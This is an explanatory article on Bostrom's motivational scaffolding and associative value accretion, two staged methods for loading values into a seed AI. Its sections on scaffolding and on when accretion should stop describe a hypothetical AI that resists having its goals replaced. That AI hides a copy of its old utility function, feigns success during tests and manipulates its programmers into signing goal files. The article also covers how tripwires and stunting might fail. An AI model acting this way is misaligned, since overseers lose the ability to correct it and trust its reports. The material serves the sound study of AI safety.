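# Motivational scaffolding and associative value accretion: two proposals for giving an AI its values in stages

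## The problem of giving a machine its final goals

Motivational scaffolding and associative value accretion are two proposals for giving an artificial intelligence human values in stages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines exceeded people in general intelligence. In motivational scaffolding, programmers give the system simple interim goals, then replace them with the intended ones once the system has concepts rich enough to express them. In associative value accretion, programmers build in a mechanism that forms new values from the system's experience, roughly as people seem to acquire theirs while growing up.

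Motivational scaffolding and associative value accretion are both answers to what Bostrom called the value-loading problem, which is how to cause an artificial agent to pursue an intended value as its final goal. The problem arises because human values are very hard to write down in a form a computer can use, and because by the time a machine could understand them unaided, it may be too late to install them.

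### Final goals, utility functions and the seed AI

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For someone saving money for a house, saving is an instrumental goal, which they would drop without regret if they inherited the house. An intelligent agent changes its instrumental goals all the time as it learns what works, but this learning gives it no similar reason to change its final goals.

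Intelligence does not supply good final goals by itself, so somebody has to arrange for a machine to value human welfare. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very capable machine could in principle have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi. Such goals are easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare, because a programmer can write a short routine that measures progress on them.

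To state the task precisely, Bostrom uses a standard tool of economics and decision theory, the utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it weights each number by a probability. Let w be a way the world might turn out, U(w) its utility, and P(w | a) its probability if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is then

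EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

where the sum runs over every w, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Offered a sure outcome that it rates at 8, or a gamble with a 90% chance of an outcome it rates at 10 and otherwise one it rates at 0, the agent gambles, since 0.9 × 10 is 9.

No real machine could carry out this sum in full. Bostrom illustrates this with a universe that contains a single computer monitor with a million pixels, each either on or off. The monitor alone has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, which is more than all the computations anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe. The formula is therefore an ideal, which a machine can approximate better as it becomes more intelligent. The number of possible outcomes also rules out the most literal way of giving a machine its values, a table listing the worth of every outcome, so U has to be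 a compact rule. Greater intelligence improves the machine's probabilities and its search for good actions, but it does not correct a U that was wrong to begin with.

Bostrom worries most about a seed AI, an early and limited system that its makers expect to improve itself until it is far more capable. The idea is a variation on Alan Turing's "child machine", a program with a fairly fixed design that acquires most of its content by learning. A seed AI can also change its own design. At first it would do so mainly by trial and error, by gathering information, or with help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms, and each version could design a more intelligent successor. Under some conditions, Bostrom thinks, this process could take a system from below human level to far above it in a short time. The final goal the system has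 when the process begins is then likely to be the final goal of the system that results, so in his account the seed AI's programmers have to do the value loading.

### Why nobody can type in happiness

Bostrom uses happiness as his example and notes that justice, freedom or ecological balance would raise similar difficulties. Suppose the programmer of a seed AI wants it to promote human happiness. In the terms above, she has to write code for a function U that scores each possible world in proportion to the happiness it contains.

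Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define one. A dictionary or a philosopher might say that happiness is the enjoyment of the potentialities in human nature, but "enjoyment", "potentialities" and "human nature" are not built-in terms either. They need definitions too, as do the words in those definitions. The programmer must continue until every term is defined using only mathematical operators and the addresses of individual memory registers, which the program already has. Until then, the machine cannot run the definition, even if a person can follow it.

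Bostrom suggests that people underestimate how long this chain is because they can't see the complexity of their own values. He compares this to sight. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, but the visual cortex has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a noisy stream of two-dimensional patterns of nerve firings, and a sizeable part of the brain's surface does little else. Judging that a friend is happy feels just as immediate, but it may rest on as much unseen processing, which nobody has been able to inspect and copy.

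Giving an agent the goal of producing a measurable sign of happiness, such as smiles counted by a camera and software, would not reliably make people happy. If it were capable enough, the agent could produce more smiles by paralysing people's facial muscles into a permanent grin than by telling jokes. If the programmer forbids interference with the face, the agent could stimulate the part of the motor cortex that controls it. Making happiness itself the goal does not obviously help. Even with a working definition of "make us happy", the agent might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres or, more efficiently, copy human minds into a computer and replay one minute of bliss for ever. Bostrom calls such results perverse instantiation, in which the agent satisfies the goal as written but violates what the programmer meant by it. These thought experiments assume an agent that pushes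 its stated goal to the limit with enormous power. Under that assumption, a nearly correct definition of the goal does not guarantee a result close to what the programmer intended.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI, released a technical report by Nate Soares on the same difficulty. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), states that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, and that what they programmed might fit their intentions poorly. The forum post *alignment is proven tractable* grants that Bostrom correctly described the state of the art in 2014. At the time, no utility function that anyone could see how to write down seemed to capture the ambiguities of language or the complexity of what people intend. The same post notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the King Midas problem,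 after the king who got exactly what he asked for.

In an endnote, Bostrom called it "perhaps just about conceivable" that better software tools could eventually overcome the difficulty of writing values in code. Programmers usually build on libraries written by specialists, and by 2014 someone with modest skills could write a webcam program that counted distinct faces without ever defining a face. But Bostrom did not develop the idea, and he judged a hand-written utility function hopelessly out of reach for a system meant to become superintelligent and act freely in the world, unless its goal was as simple as calculating pi.

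### Choosing values, describing them and loading them

It is easy to confuse several tasks here. A comment on *Superintelligence 20* (Katja Grace, 2015), a post about the chapter for a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book, separated three of them: working out what people want, writing it down formally, and causing the AI to be motivated by it. A reply proposed that only the last is value loading proper.

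Bostrom leaves the first task, the more philosophical question of what one would want a superintelligence to want, to a separate chapter. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* similarly divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a normative part (which values) and a technical part (getting systems to act on them). The happiness example belongs to the second task. Another participant in Grace's discussion thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in the first two tasks, since a fully formal account of human values would already be 99% of the way to machine code. That may be so, but it assumes that somebody writes the account. Scaffolding and accretion are both meant to accomplish the third task without a person finishing the second by hand. The machine would instead develop the concepts that the programmer could not spell out.

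Such a plan works only if the machine acts on human intentions as well as understanding them. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand them easily but doubts that it would act on them. In his view, it could know exactly what its programmers meant by "happiness" and remain indifferent, because its final goal is whatever their code specifies. It would care about their meaning at most as a means to that goal, for example to seem cooperative. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes at length, sees no great technical difficulty in getting a machine that understands human intentions to obey them. Others soon adopted the book's name for the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used it as the title of his reply to the website Edge's question about machines that think, *The Value Loading Problem* (2015).

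### The timing problem

If the machine is to develop the concept of happiness on its own, its programmers have to decide when to attach its motivation to that concept. If they try too early, the seed AI will have no concept of a person, or of a person's life going well, so it cannot represent the goal of making people's lives go well, however they phrase the instruction. If they wait until it has these concepts, it may also understand that they mean to change its goals, and it may be able to stop them. It would also have a reason to stop them, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent's present final goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

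The timing problem is that an unintelligent system cannot represent the intended value, and a very intelligent one may resist being given it. Confining the finished system does little to avoid this problem, because Bostrom regards limits on what a machine can do as a temporary measure at best. Unless the system will be confined permanently, its goals have to be right at some point.

Bostrom states the problem cautiously. He writes that the early system "might lack" the capacity to represent human values and that the later one "may be able" to resist, but he doesn't say which ability arrives first. The programmers have a period in which they can safely act only if the system comes to understand human values while it is still too weak or too naive to obstruct them. Even then, the period might be brief if the system is improving itself quickly.

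In a note to her post, Grace asked why we could not design a system clever enough to represent human values, write in the right goal while it is switched off and unable to resist, and only then turn it on. She took Bostrom's thinking to be that the system probably has to run for a time before it can represent human values, because it gets the necessary concepts by interacting with the world. A newly built machine may have an excellent capacity to learn, but it does not yet know what a person is. Once it is running and choosing actions, it must be choosing them by some standard. So by the time it has the concepts, it already has other motivations, which could give it a reason to resist the new goal.

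Language models support the first half of this reasoning. They acquire concepts by training on large amounts of human text, without anyone writing definitions. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) examined text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a passage of text into a list of numbers. The researchers reduced those numbers to a single axis and used it on a test from the ETHICS collection, where the task is to judge which of two situations is more pleasant. The axis gave the right answer 73.7% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the axis tracks something real about human wellbeing. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after training on the whole ETHICS training set. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude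 Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic.

The second half of the reasoning is harder to apply to a model that learns to predict text. Grace's machine pursues goals in the world while it learns about it. A text-predicting model also has to run in order to learn, but it is much less clear that it has a final goal during that time, or anything it would want to protect. If it has none, its makers may get a model that has concepts such as wellbeing and doesn't resist being given a final goal. They would still have to give it a motive to promote wellbeing, because having the concept doesn't provide one.

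Bostrom's chapter covers eight techniques for loading values. The first three are writing out the utility function by hand, breeding agents by simulated evolution, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. He thinks poorly of all three as ways to load complex human values. He then discusses associative value accretion and motivational scaffolding, followed by value learning (the agent has one fixed final goal that refers to human values, and learns what it requires), adjusting the motivations of digitally copied human brains, and building institutions of agents that keep each other in check. The two staged proposals handle the timing problem differently. Scaffolding lets the system learn under goals everyone knows are provisional, and depends on replacing them before the system can refuse the change. Accretion gives the seed AI a way to acquire values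 from the start, so that its final goals form around the right concepts as those concepts appear.

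## Motivational scaffolding: simple goals first, the intended goals later

Bostrom sets out motivational scaffolding in little more than a page. Programmers give a seed AI simple final goals, called scaffold goals, which they can code or install by some other workable method. The system runs, learns about the world and develops richer concepts. The programmers then use those concepts to write the successor goal, the final goal they wanted all along, and replace the scaffold goals with it. The system is meant to grow into a superintelligence only after this replacement.

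### What the programmers gain by waiting

The main attraction is that nobody has to define happiness in code. The machine forms its own concept of happiness as it learns and stores it somewhere in its memory. The programmer has to find that concept and define the new goal in terms of it. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 20* remarked that scaffolding sounds like a solution to the problem of writing values down formally. That seems fair if the programmer can find the concept and check that it is the right one.

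Value learning, which keeps one final goal throughout, is harder to start. Ideally, Bostrom writes, its programmers would install the right motivation before the system could fully represent human concepts. They would have to specify which part of the system's thinking holds its final value while everything around that part remained open to revision. The system might later go through the equivalent of a scientific revolution and discover that its earlier ways of thinking about value were confused. Scaffolding lets the programmers wait until some of that upheaval is over before they install the intended goals.

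If the replacement succeeds, goal-content integrity also helps the programmers, because the system then has the same instrumental reason to protect the successor goal as it had for protecting the scaffold goals.

### An example: from pi to happiness

Suppose the scaffold goal is to calculate digits of pi and the successor goal is to promote human happiness. The programmers write a utility function U1(w) that counts the correct digits of pi the system produces in world w.

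The programmers then run the system, and they need it to learn about people. A scaffold goal of computing digits of pi gives it little reason to do so. Its best reason would be that people control its electricity supply, which the programmers especially don't want it to dwell on. So in this example they separate the learning from the goal by having one component read a large library of text and build a model of the world, whatever the rest of the system is doing. In time the model includes people, and the difference between a life that is going well and one that is going badly.

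Next, the programmers look in the model for its concept of happiness. They test it on cases they have already judged, such as a wedding, a bereavement, a face paralysed into a grin and a patient with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. If the scores match a thoughtful person's judgement, they write a second function, U2(w), which adds up the happiness in world w according to that concept. They pause the system, replace U1 with U2 and restart it. The system keeps its knowledge of pi, but it will calculate more digits only if that makes people happier.

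The forum post *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* describes a similar change in a person. It asks readers to imagine that the moon has come to matter a great deal to them. They would spend more time gazing at it, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a NASA trip, and strongly oppose a supervillain who planned to blow it up. They could change in this way without learning anything new about the moon. According to the post, this is because one part of the brain, roughly the cortex, has thoughts, and another, roughly the basal ganglia, assigns a value to them. Replacing U1 with U2 is easy to picture in a machine with that division. If the same circuits hold both a machine's knowledge and its motives, its programmers may find no separate U1 to remove.

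The programmers might avoid searching the machine's internals. In a note to *Superintelligence 20*, Grace mentions Kaj Sotala's writing on how to get an AI to learn human-like concepts. She says that if a question-answering system had such concepts, one could build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action would best advance a goal stated in ordinary language. The successor goal could then be the English sentence "make people happy". Grace warns that this scheme is not necessarily safe as it stands. In the pi example, the answers would come from a system whose goal is still to produce digits of pi, so it might recommend whatever leads to more of them.

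Checking the concept may be the hardest part of the example. The wellbeing axis from OpenAI's text-embedding model ranked the more pleasant of two situations higher about three-quarters of the time, but it would make a terrible U2. A powerful agent searching for the highest-scoring world could easily find one that scores well only because of an error in the axis.

### Keeping the system weak until the replacement

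The scaffold goals are final goals for the AI, so Bostrom expects that it might resist having them replaced. If it resists successfully, the method fails, and in the example the result could be a superintelligence that wants digits of pi and turns much of the planet into computers to calculate them. Bostrom therefore suggests precautions, some limiting what the system can do and others changing what it wants.

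The programmers can limit the system by what Bostrom calls stunting, for instance by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory. Too little stunting may let the AI work out how to make itself more intelligent, while too much leaves it as unintelligent as ordinary software. Scaffolding makes this dilemma somewhat easier, because the limits have to hold only until the programmers replace the simple goals with the intended ones. The programmers want the system to be capable enough to represent happiness but not yet capable enough to obstruct them. Bostrom thinks limits on hardware could also slow a developing system's gains and let its makers test it at several levels of ability.

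Withholding information from the system would be a poor substitute. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a lot about the instruments and methods used to obtain them, and about the brains and societies that produced them. A scaffolded system also has to learn about people, because the plan depends on its concepts of persons and their welfare.

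For this reason Bostrom proposes that the programmers suppress the abilities that strategy and "Machiavellian scheming" require, and let "(apparently) more innocuous" abilities develop further. The system in the example might learn to recognise from a story that a widow is grieving, while the programmers prevent it from forming plans that run for weeks or depend on misleading anyone. But understanding stories may be less innocuous than it appears. To understand why a character in a novel lies to her husband, a reader has to follow the lie, and it is an open question whether a machine can gain that understanding without also becoming better at lying.

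Elsewhere in the book Bostrom recommends using tripwires during development, which are diagnostic tests that shut the system down if they detect signs of danger. They suit scaffolding well. Programmers could measure the AI's skills at frequent intervals and pause it if it improved faster than they expected. They could also monitor how it represents its final values, and shut it down for review if it changed that representation. A more ambitious tripwire would scan its thinking for the moment when it first forms the intention to conceal something. Bostrom also suggests a fake internet connection that shuts the AI down if it tries to use it.

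These devices depend on the people who run the project. Bostrom notes that even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on after a token repair. He also doubts that any tripwire would contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around any safeguard people devised. The programmers therefore have to replace the system's simple goals before it becomes superintelligent.

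### Making the system want to help

The programmers can also add scaffold goals that make the replacement easier. Bostrom's most direct suggestion is a goal of welcoming the programmers' guidance while the system runs, including letting them replace any of its current goals. A system with this goal would frustrate one of its own final goals if it resisted such a change.

How much it welcomes guidance depends on how strongly it wants other things. Suppose the programmers change the pi calculator's utility function to

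U1(w) = d(w) + b × g(w)

where d is the number of digits it produces, g is 1 if it lets the programmers change its goals whenever they choose and 0 if it obstructs them, and b is the weight they give to guidance. Suppose it expects to produce 1,000,000 digits if it successfully resists and 10,000 if it accepts the happiness goal. Resisting is worth 1,000,000 and accepting is worth 10,000 + b, so it accepts only if b is greater than 990,000. If it later sees a way to seize enough computers for a billion digits, the old b is far too small. The programmers could prevent this by giving no credit for digits beyond the first million. Any b above 1,000,000 would then be enough, however capable the system became.

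The programmers still have to define g in code, which again means translating human words such as "lets", "programmers" and "choose". They might settle for a crude version in which g is 1 if the system installs any new goal file that carries their digital signature. A naive system would probably just install the file, but a cunning one could get the same score by persuading the programmers to sign a file that suited it. The guidance goal therefore works best while the limits on the system's strategic ability hold. In an endnote, Bostrom mentions an alternative design that would make the AI indifferent to having its goal replaced.

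Bostrom also suggests making the system want to be transparent about its values and strategies. The programmers need this to check that it has formed the right concept of happiness and to find out whether it plans to resist. Some tripwires also depend on this transparency, because programmers can't scan for an intention to deceive unless they can recognise intentions in the system's workings. Bostrom notes that some neural networks store information in ways that don't correspond to human concepts, and he thinks this may be a reason to avoid such networks. Today's language models are neural networks, although researchers have found some recognisable human concepts inside them.

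Another scaffold goal would be to develop an architecture that the programmers can easily understand and later fit with a humanly meaningful final goal. A seed AI redesigns itself, so its makers may gradually lose track of where its components are. With this goal, the pi calculator would try to keep its utility function in one identifiable place and its concept of happiness in another, even if scattering them would make it slightly faster.

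Finally, the scaffold could include what Bostrom calls domesticity, meaning goals that limit the system's ambitions, such as using few computing resources. An AI that calculates pi and wants to stay within its allotted machines has less reason to acquire the power it would need to resist having its goals replaced. Domesticity may also be the easiest of these goals to install, since Bostrom's chapter summary lists it as the only kind of value for which writing out the goal by hand may hold promise. Programmers could still get it wrong if, for example, they ask the AI to minimise its impact on the world but their measure of impact doesn't match what people would count as large or small. Bostrom sees domesticity as a natural partner to physical confinement, because an AI that found a way out would still not want to leave.

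Somebody has to load all of these scaffold goals, so scaffolding does not entirely avoid the value-loading problem. It does make the problem smaller, because the guidance goal only has to work tolerably well, for a limited time, in a system too weak to exploit its loopholes, whereas the successor goal has to keep working in a superintelligence.

### A scaffold goal that replaces itself

Bostrom extends the idea to a seed AI whose only final goal is to replace that goal with a different one, which the programmers may have specified only indirectly. In the happiness example, they might write down the successor goal, seal it in an envelope and give the AI the goal "replace this goal with the one in the envelope". This AI would want its goal replaced, unlike one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi.

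The envelope is Bostrom's illustration of value learning, where the agent's goal is to promote whatever the letter describes. The two designs are closely related, and he notes that they share some problems. *Superintelligence 21*, the following week's post for the reading group, compares a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The helper acts on a best guess and keeps finding out more. If the first guess is wrong, the helper still wants to help the friend and so has a reason to correct it. A self-replacing agent would be like a helper who decides that the friend needs money, acquires a permanent desire for her to have money, and stops caring about what she needs. A mistake would then be hard to undo, because the agent would have an instrumental reason to defend the mistaken goal.

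Referring to the letter is also harder than it looks. Bostrom points out that an agent told to promote the values in an envelope might open it and write in an easier goal, such as ensuring that every integer has a larger one. The programmers could refer to the letter as it stood at a particular time, but then they would have to define time. If they defined it by a clock, the agent might move the clock's hands. A self-replacing agent could be especially prone to such tricks because it cares only that the replacement follows the wording of its goal, not what the new goal will bring about.

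Bostrom considers a similar approach for decision theory, the rules by which an agent turns its beliefs and goals into choices. A seed AI might start with simple, dependable rules that ignore exotic considerations and replace themselves with better ones once certain conditions hold. He worries that without this simplification, the AI might make an irreversible mistake while still learning, such as rewriting itself to follow a flawed decision theory permanently. He leaves open whether the approach could work.

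Replacing the goal permanently raises another difficulty, whoever carries out the replacement. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) argues that an agent cannot finish learning human values before it starts acting on them, because new people with unknown values keep being born. The new goal could cover them if it referred to people's happiness in general, but not if it listed what present people enjoy.

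### How the replacement could go wrong

Bostrom names two downsides. One is that the AI could become too powerful while it still has its scaffold goals. It might then use force or what he calls "quiet subversion" to prevent those goals from being replaced, and it could keep them as it grew into a superintelligence.

Quiet subversion would be hard to notice. The pi calculator might hide a copy of U1 and restore it later. It might also let the programmers believe they had succeeded, and make people happy for as long as they were testing it. A system whose goal really was to make people happy would pass the same tests. This gives the programmers a reason to choose scaffold goals partly by what would happen if they never managed to remove them. If they were stuck with a pi calculator, it would be much safer for its goal to be a million digits than as many as possible, because it would have nothing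 left to pursue after the millionth.

The other downside is that the intended goal might not be much easier to install in a human-level AI than in a primitive one. Bostrom compares a seed AI to a blank slate on which programmers can inscribe whatever structures they find helpful. By the time the system has the right concepts, it may also have a complicated architecture that nobody fully understands and that is hard to change. In that case, the programmers could wait for the system to develop the concept of happiness and then be unable to connect a goal to it.

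Bostrom's possible reply is to give the seed AI scaffold goals that make it want an architecture suited to the later change of goals, so that the system's own growth helps its programmers. He is unsure how easy it would be to give a seed AI such goals, and he does not see how even an ideally motivated one could do much better than the human team at designing a good architecture. It starts out less capable than its programmers, and they should have replaced its goals by the time it surpasses them.

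The second doubt may rest on too high a standard for the seed AI. The reply can work even if the AI is no better an architect than its makers, since it would help a good deal if the AI avoided making itself harder to understand as it improved. The programmers would still have to express "harder to understand" in a form an early system can use, so the first doubt remains.

### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom ends his chapter with a table that rates each technique. He judges it too early to tell how difficult the central task of motivational scaffolding would be. The system has to develop high-level representations that people can read, while its makers keep its capabilities below the dangerous level, and the makers then have to use those representations to design a new goal system. But he writes that the approach "might hold considerable promise". He is more favorable toward value learning, which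 he says might be the most ideal solution if someone could make it work.

Bostrom warns that scaffolding is untested and would put off much of the hard work on safety until people were developing human-level AI. He does not want anyone to treat that delay as an excuse for a "lackadaisical attitude" to the control problem in the meantime. A team that took the warning seriously would practise on weak systems first, learning to find concepts inside them, change their goals, and check that the old goals had gone, because its first attempt on a human-level system might be its only one.

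## Associative value accretion: values formed from experience

People acquire their values without the replacement of goals that motivational scaffolding depends on. Most children grow into adults who care about other people for their own sake. Bostrom asks how this happens, and whether a machine could form its values in a similar way.

### How people come to want new things

Bostrom starts from a model of human development that he admits is oversimplified. A person begins life with a few simple preferences, such as an aversion to harmful stimuli, and with dispositions to acquire more preferences in response to experience. One such disposition might lead people to want the objects and behaviours that their culture values and rewards. Evolution shaped both the preferences and the dispositions, but an adult's values depend on what has happened to her.

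Suppose Harry loves Sally and wants her life to go well for its own sake. To have this goal he needs, among other things, the concepts of a person and of well-being. His DNA doesn't contain these concepts, only instructions for building a brain that develops them over several years in a typical human environment. If Harry had never met Sally, he might have fallen in love with someone else, and his final goals would have been different.

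The same story fits the notation of utility functions. Let U0(w) be Harry's utility function before he meets Sally. Once he loves her, it becomes

U1(w) = U0(w) + c × s(w)

where s(w) is how well Sally's life goes in world w, and c is how much he cares about it. The accretion mechanism is whatever turned U0 into U1. An engineer who copied Harry's development would have to build that mechanism but would never have to write s, because Harry's experience supplies it.

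Bostrom distinguishes this process from ordinary reinforcement learning. A program that learns backgammon by reinforcement gets better at estimating how good each board position is, but it values positions only as a means to reward, which was its final goal from the start. Harry's concern for Sally is a new final goal, which he would keep even if he gained nothing from it. According to shard theory, a later account of how values form, training by reward does not have to produce an agent that wants reward.

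Bostrom's simplest example of accretion is filial imprinting, which occurs in birds that leave the nest soon after hatching. During its first day, a chick acquires a desire to stay close to an object that moves in a suitable way. Its genes fix only the general disposition, and experience supplies the object. A very short computer program could do the same without containing any description of a hen. It would detect something that moves in the right way, store its appearance, and from then on assign value to being near whatever matches. The mechanism works because the first suitable moving object a chick sees is nearly always its mother, but a chick that sees a farmer's boot first may follow the boot.

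### Why values form around people and not flowerpots

As an adult, Harry has thousands of concepts, including that of a flowerpot, and he could in principle have come to care about flowerpots for their own sake. Bostrom infers that some innate mechanism leads values to form around concepts such as "person" and "well-being" instead. He adds that nobody understands the mechanism's details well, and that in humans it is probably "complex and multifarious".

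The forum post *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues against the idea that genes build a circuit that checks the part of the brain where the concept of a person is and attaches value to whatever is there. The brain has to learn the concept, so the genes would have to specify its location before the learning happens. In people blind from birth, brain areas develop dramatically different functions, so their concept of a person is probably in a very different place. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it, and they would lack whatever values the circuit was supposed to produce. Since people born blind plainly do care about others, such a circuit can't be the main reason people care about others.

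This argument leaves room for cruder mechanisms. Genes might attach value to voices, faces or being held, and the child's later concept of a person could then inherit that value. A blind child would not see faces but would still hear voices and be held. This mechanism would be closer to the chick's, in which genes make the chick respond to a kind of movement and it learns the rest from experience.

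An accretion mechanism for a seed AI would face much the same problem as the genes, because it would have to find the right concepts without a programmer's help. In motivational scaffolding, the programmer can look for the concept of a person once the system has learned it.

### How much information a genome can hold

Because genes only have to encode a mechanism for acquiring goals, Bostrom concludes that people can have final goals containing more information than the genome itself could hold. He gives no figures, but the genome's side of the comparison is easy to estimate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

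3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

Only part of the human genome can specify what people want, because it also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body.

The information in a person's final goals is much harder to measure, because it depends on what counts as part of a goal. Suppose Harry already has a million concepts, and we only need to record which of them he cares about and how strongly. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one concept from a million. With another 20 bits for strength, 10,000 final goals would take up 50 kilobytes, which would fit in the genome thousands of times over.

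The total is far larger if a goal includes the concepts it refers to. Harry's goal would then include his memory of Sally's face and history, along with everything he knows about how a life can go well or badly. The brain has room for this. It has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each stored a single bit, they would hold about 16,000 times as much as the genome. But most of what a brain stores has little to do with what its owner wants, so this figure is a very loose upper limit. Bostrom's claim is plausible if the concepts count as part of the goals, and probably false if they don't.

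His broader point holds either way. A record such as "cares about concept number 618,204" means nothing until a brain has formed that concept. The genome therefore couldn't list Harry's adult goals, even if the list took up little space. It has to encode a way to form them.

The comparison also bears on a dispute among readers of Bostrom's book about whether values are complex. Grace's notes to *Superintelligence 20* mention that the philosopher Toby Ord thought people around the LessWrong forum were too confident that they are. One participant explained the intuition behind simplicity by saying that the universe turned out to consist of roughly 12 kinds of elementary particle, so morality, if it is real, may be simple too. Another replied that history, geography and zoology are complicated even though physics is simple. Both were talking about morality, whereas Bostrom's comparison concerns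 what people actually want, which could be complex even if the moral truth is simple.

It is encouraging for engineers that the human genome, a specification of less than a gigabyte, can produce an agent with rich values that nobody wrote down, given a suitable environment. Such a specification isn't easy to find, though. As plain text, 775 megabytes would fill several hundred long books, and the genome also needs a living cell to read it. We also can't tell whether values are good from the amount of information they contain, since a man who lives for his collection of flowerpots may have final goals as intricate as Harry's.

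### Copying the human mechanism or inventing another

Bostrom thinks copying the human mechanism closely is unpromising. Evolution took a very long time to produce it, and that work might be hard for people to repeat. It also presumably depends on the design of the human brain, so it might not work in a machine with a different design. A whole brain emulation, a detailed digital copy of a human brain, would be an exception. But anyone who could make one could instead copy an adult who already had human values, which seems easier than raising a digital infant.

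A successful copy might still not acquire human values. In an endnote, Bostrom points out that the machine would also need an upbringing very like an ordinary child's, which would be difficult to arrange. Even with the right upbringing, a subtle difference in innate dispositions could produce a very different reaction to the same event. When two brothers lose the same dog, one may become gentler with animals while the other resolves never to get attached to anything again. A designer who got the mechanism 99% right therefore couldn't assume that the resulting values would be 99% right. Bostrom allows that future drugs or brain implants, or their digital equivalents, might make accretion more reliable in human-like minds.

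Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were much more hopeful about teaching ethics to machines, but they had similar doubts about copying people. They worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they observed that human empathy has roots in an infant's physical contact with its parents and in people's ability to synchronise their breathing with others nearby. A human-like mind in a metal robot, a video game or a text chat would lack both, and they saw no reason to expect predictable or positive results from giving such a mind human-like motives. They also worried that people often behave badly when they have great power over others, and that a more powerful machine with the same motives might do so too.

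Bostrom suggests an "unabashedly artificial" substitute, a mechanism that would bring accurate representations of complex human values into the AI's goals without imitating how a brain does it. The AI would not need to react to everything as a person would. He thinks it might be better if it didn't, because human nature includes a tendency to evil that would be intolerable in a system about to gain overwhelming power. The designers could try to give the AI a stronger tendency than most people have to acquire altruistic and compassionate goals.

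Designers would have to change the human way of forming values in very particular directions, since a random change would be unlikely to improve it. They would still rely on the AI to generalise from its experience roughly as people do. For example, a child whose parents teach her to share her toys may gather that the lesson is about other people's feelings, and years later share the credit for a piece of work. An AI given the same lessons might instead acquire the goal of distributing toys evenly, and cut a toy in half to make the shares equal. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone could build a mechanism that departs from human nature only where its designers want it to.

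Bostrom repeats this worry in the table at the end of his chapter. A bad approximation of the human dispositions may produce an AI that generalises differently from people and so acquires unintended final goals. Its makers might not notice, because the AI could behave exactly like a child in every lesson about toys and still go badly wrong in a case they hadn't tried. Bostrom concludes that only further research will show how difficult it would be to make accretion precise enough. Researchers have since begun using experiments on language models to measure how far trained values spread beyond the cases developers taught.

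### When the mechanism should stop

An accretion mechanism keeps changing an agent's final goals for as long as it runs. The agent has a reason to turn it off, because its current goals are more likely to be achieved if it keeps them (goal-content integrity). Bostrom expects that an AI may come to see the mechanism as a corrupting influence at a certain stage of its development.

Suppose an AI works in a hospital and cares about its patients. By its present goals, spending a year entirely on them is worth 100. It predicts that its experiences over the coming months will give it a second final goal, which will take up half of its time. If it leaves on the mechanism that forms new goals, it therefore expects to lose 50. The loss is the same whether the second goal is to help patients in other hospitals or to collect flowerpots, unless the AI already cares about something that favours one of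 them. The AI therefore has as much reason to prevent good additions to its values as bad ones.

Bostrom does not think the shutdown is necessarily bad, since it could protect good values once the AI has them. It has to happen after the right values form and before unintended ones overwrite them. If it happens too early, the AI might resemble a person whose values froze at the age of four, fiercely attached to her parents and uninterested in justice. Years of bad influences might replace the AI's concern for the patients if it happens too late.

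Timing is simple for the chick, because it imprints during its first day, when its mother is usually there. Programmers could give an AI's mechanism a fixed period in which to work, but they would have to know how long the AI needs to acquire something as complicated as concern for human welfare, and they would have to prevent it from ending the period early. The AI acquires good values through experience of people, but it can disable the mechanism once it understands its own workings. If it learned engineering quickly and met few people, it might be able to lock in its goals long before they were good.

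People seldom try to stop their own values from changing, which might suggest that an AI wouldn't either. In another endnote, Bostrom offers five possible reasons for the human case:

1. People are not much like coldly calculating maximisers of a utility function.
2. They may have no convenient way to alter how they acquire values.
3. They may gain from truly acquiring new values, because others can partly see through them and constant pretence would be hard work.
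4. They do sometimes resist, for example when they try to avoid the influence of bad company.
5. They may place some final value on being the kind of agent that acquires new values in normal human ways.

The second reason would not protect a seed AI's mechanism for long, since its programmers expect it to learn to redesign itself. The third might apply as long as the programmers could read the AI's goals. They could try to build in the fifth by giving the AI a final goal of continuing to learn its values from people. The AI would then have less reason to seal its goals early, but it might also keep the mechanism running for too long.

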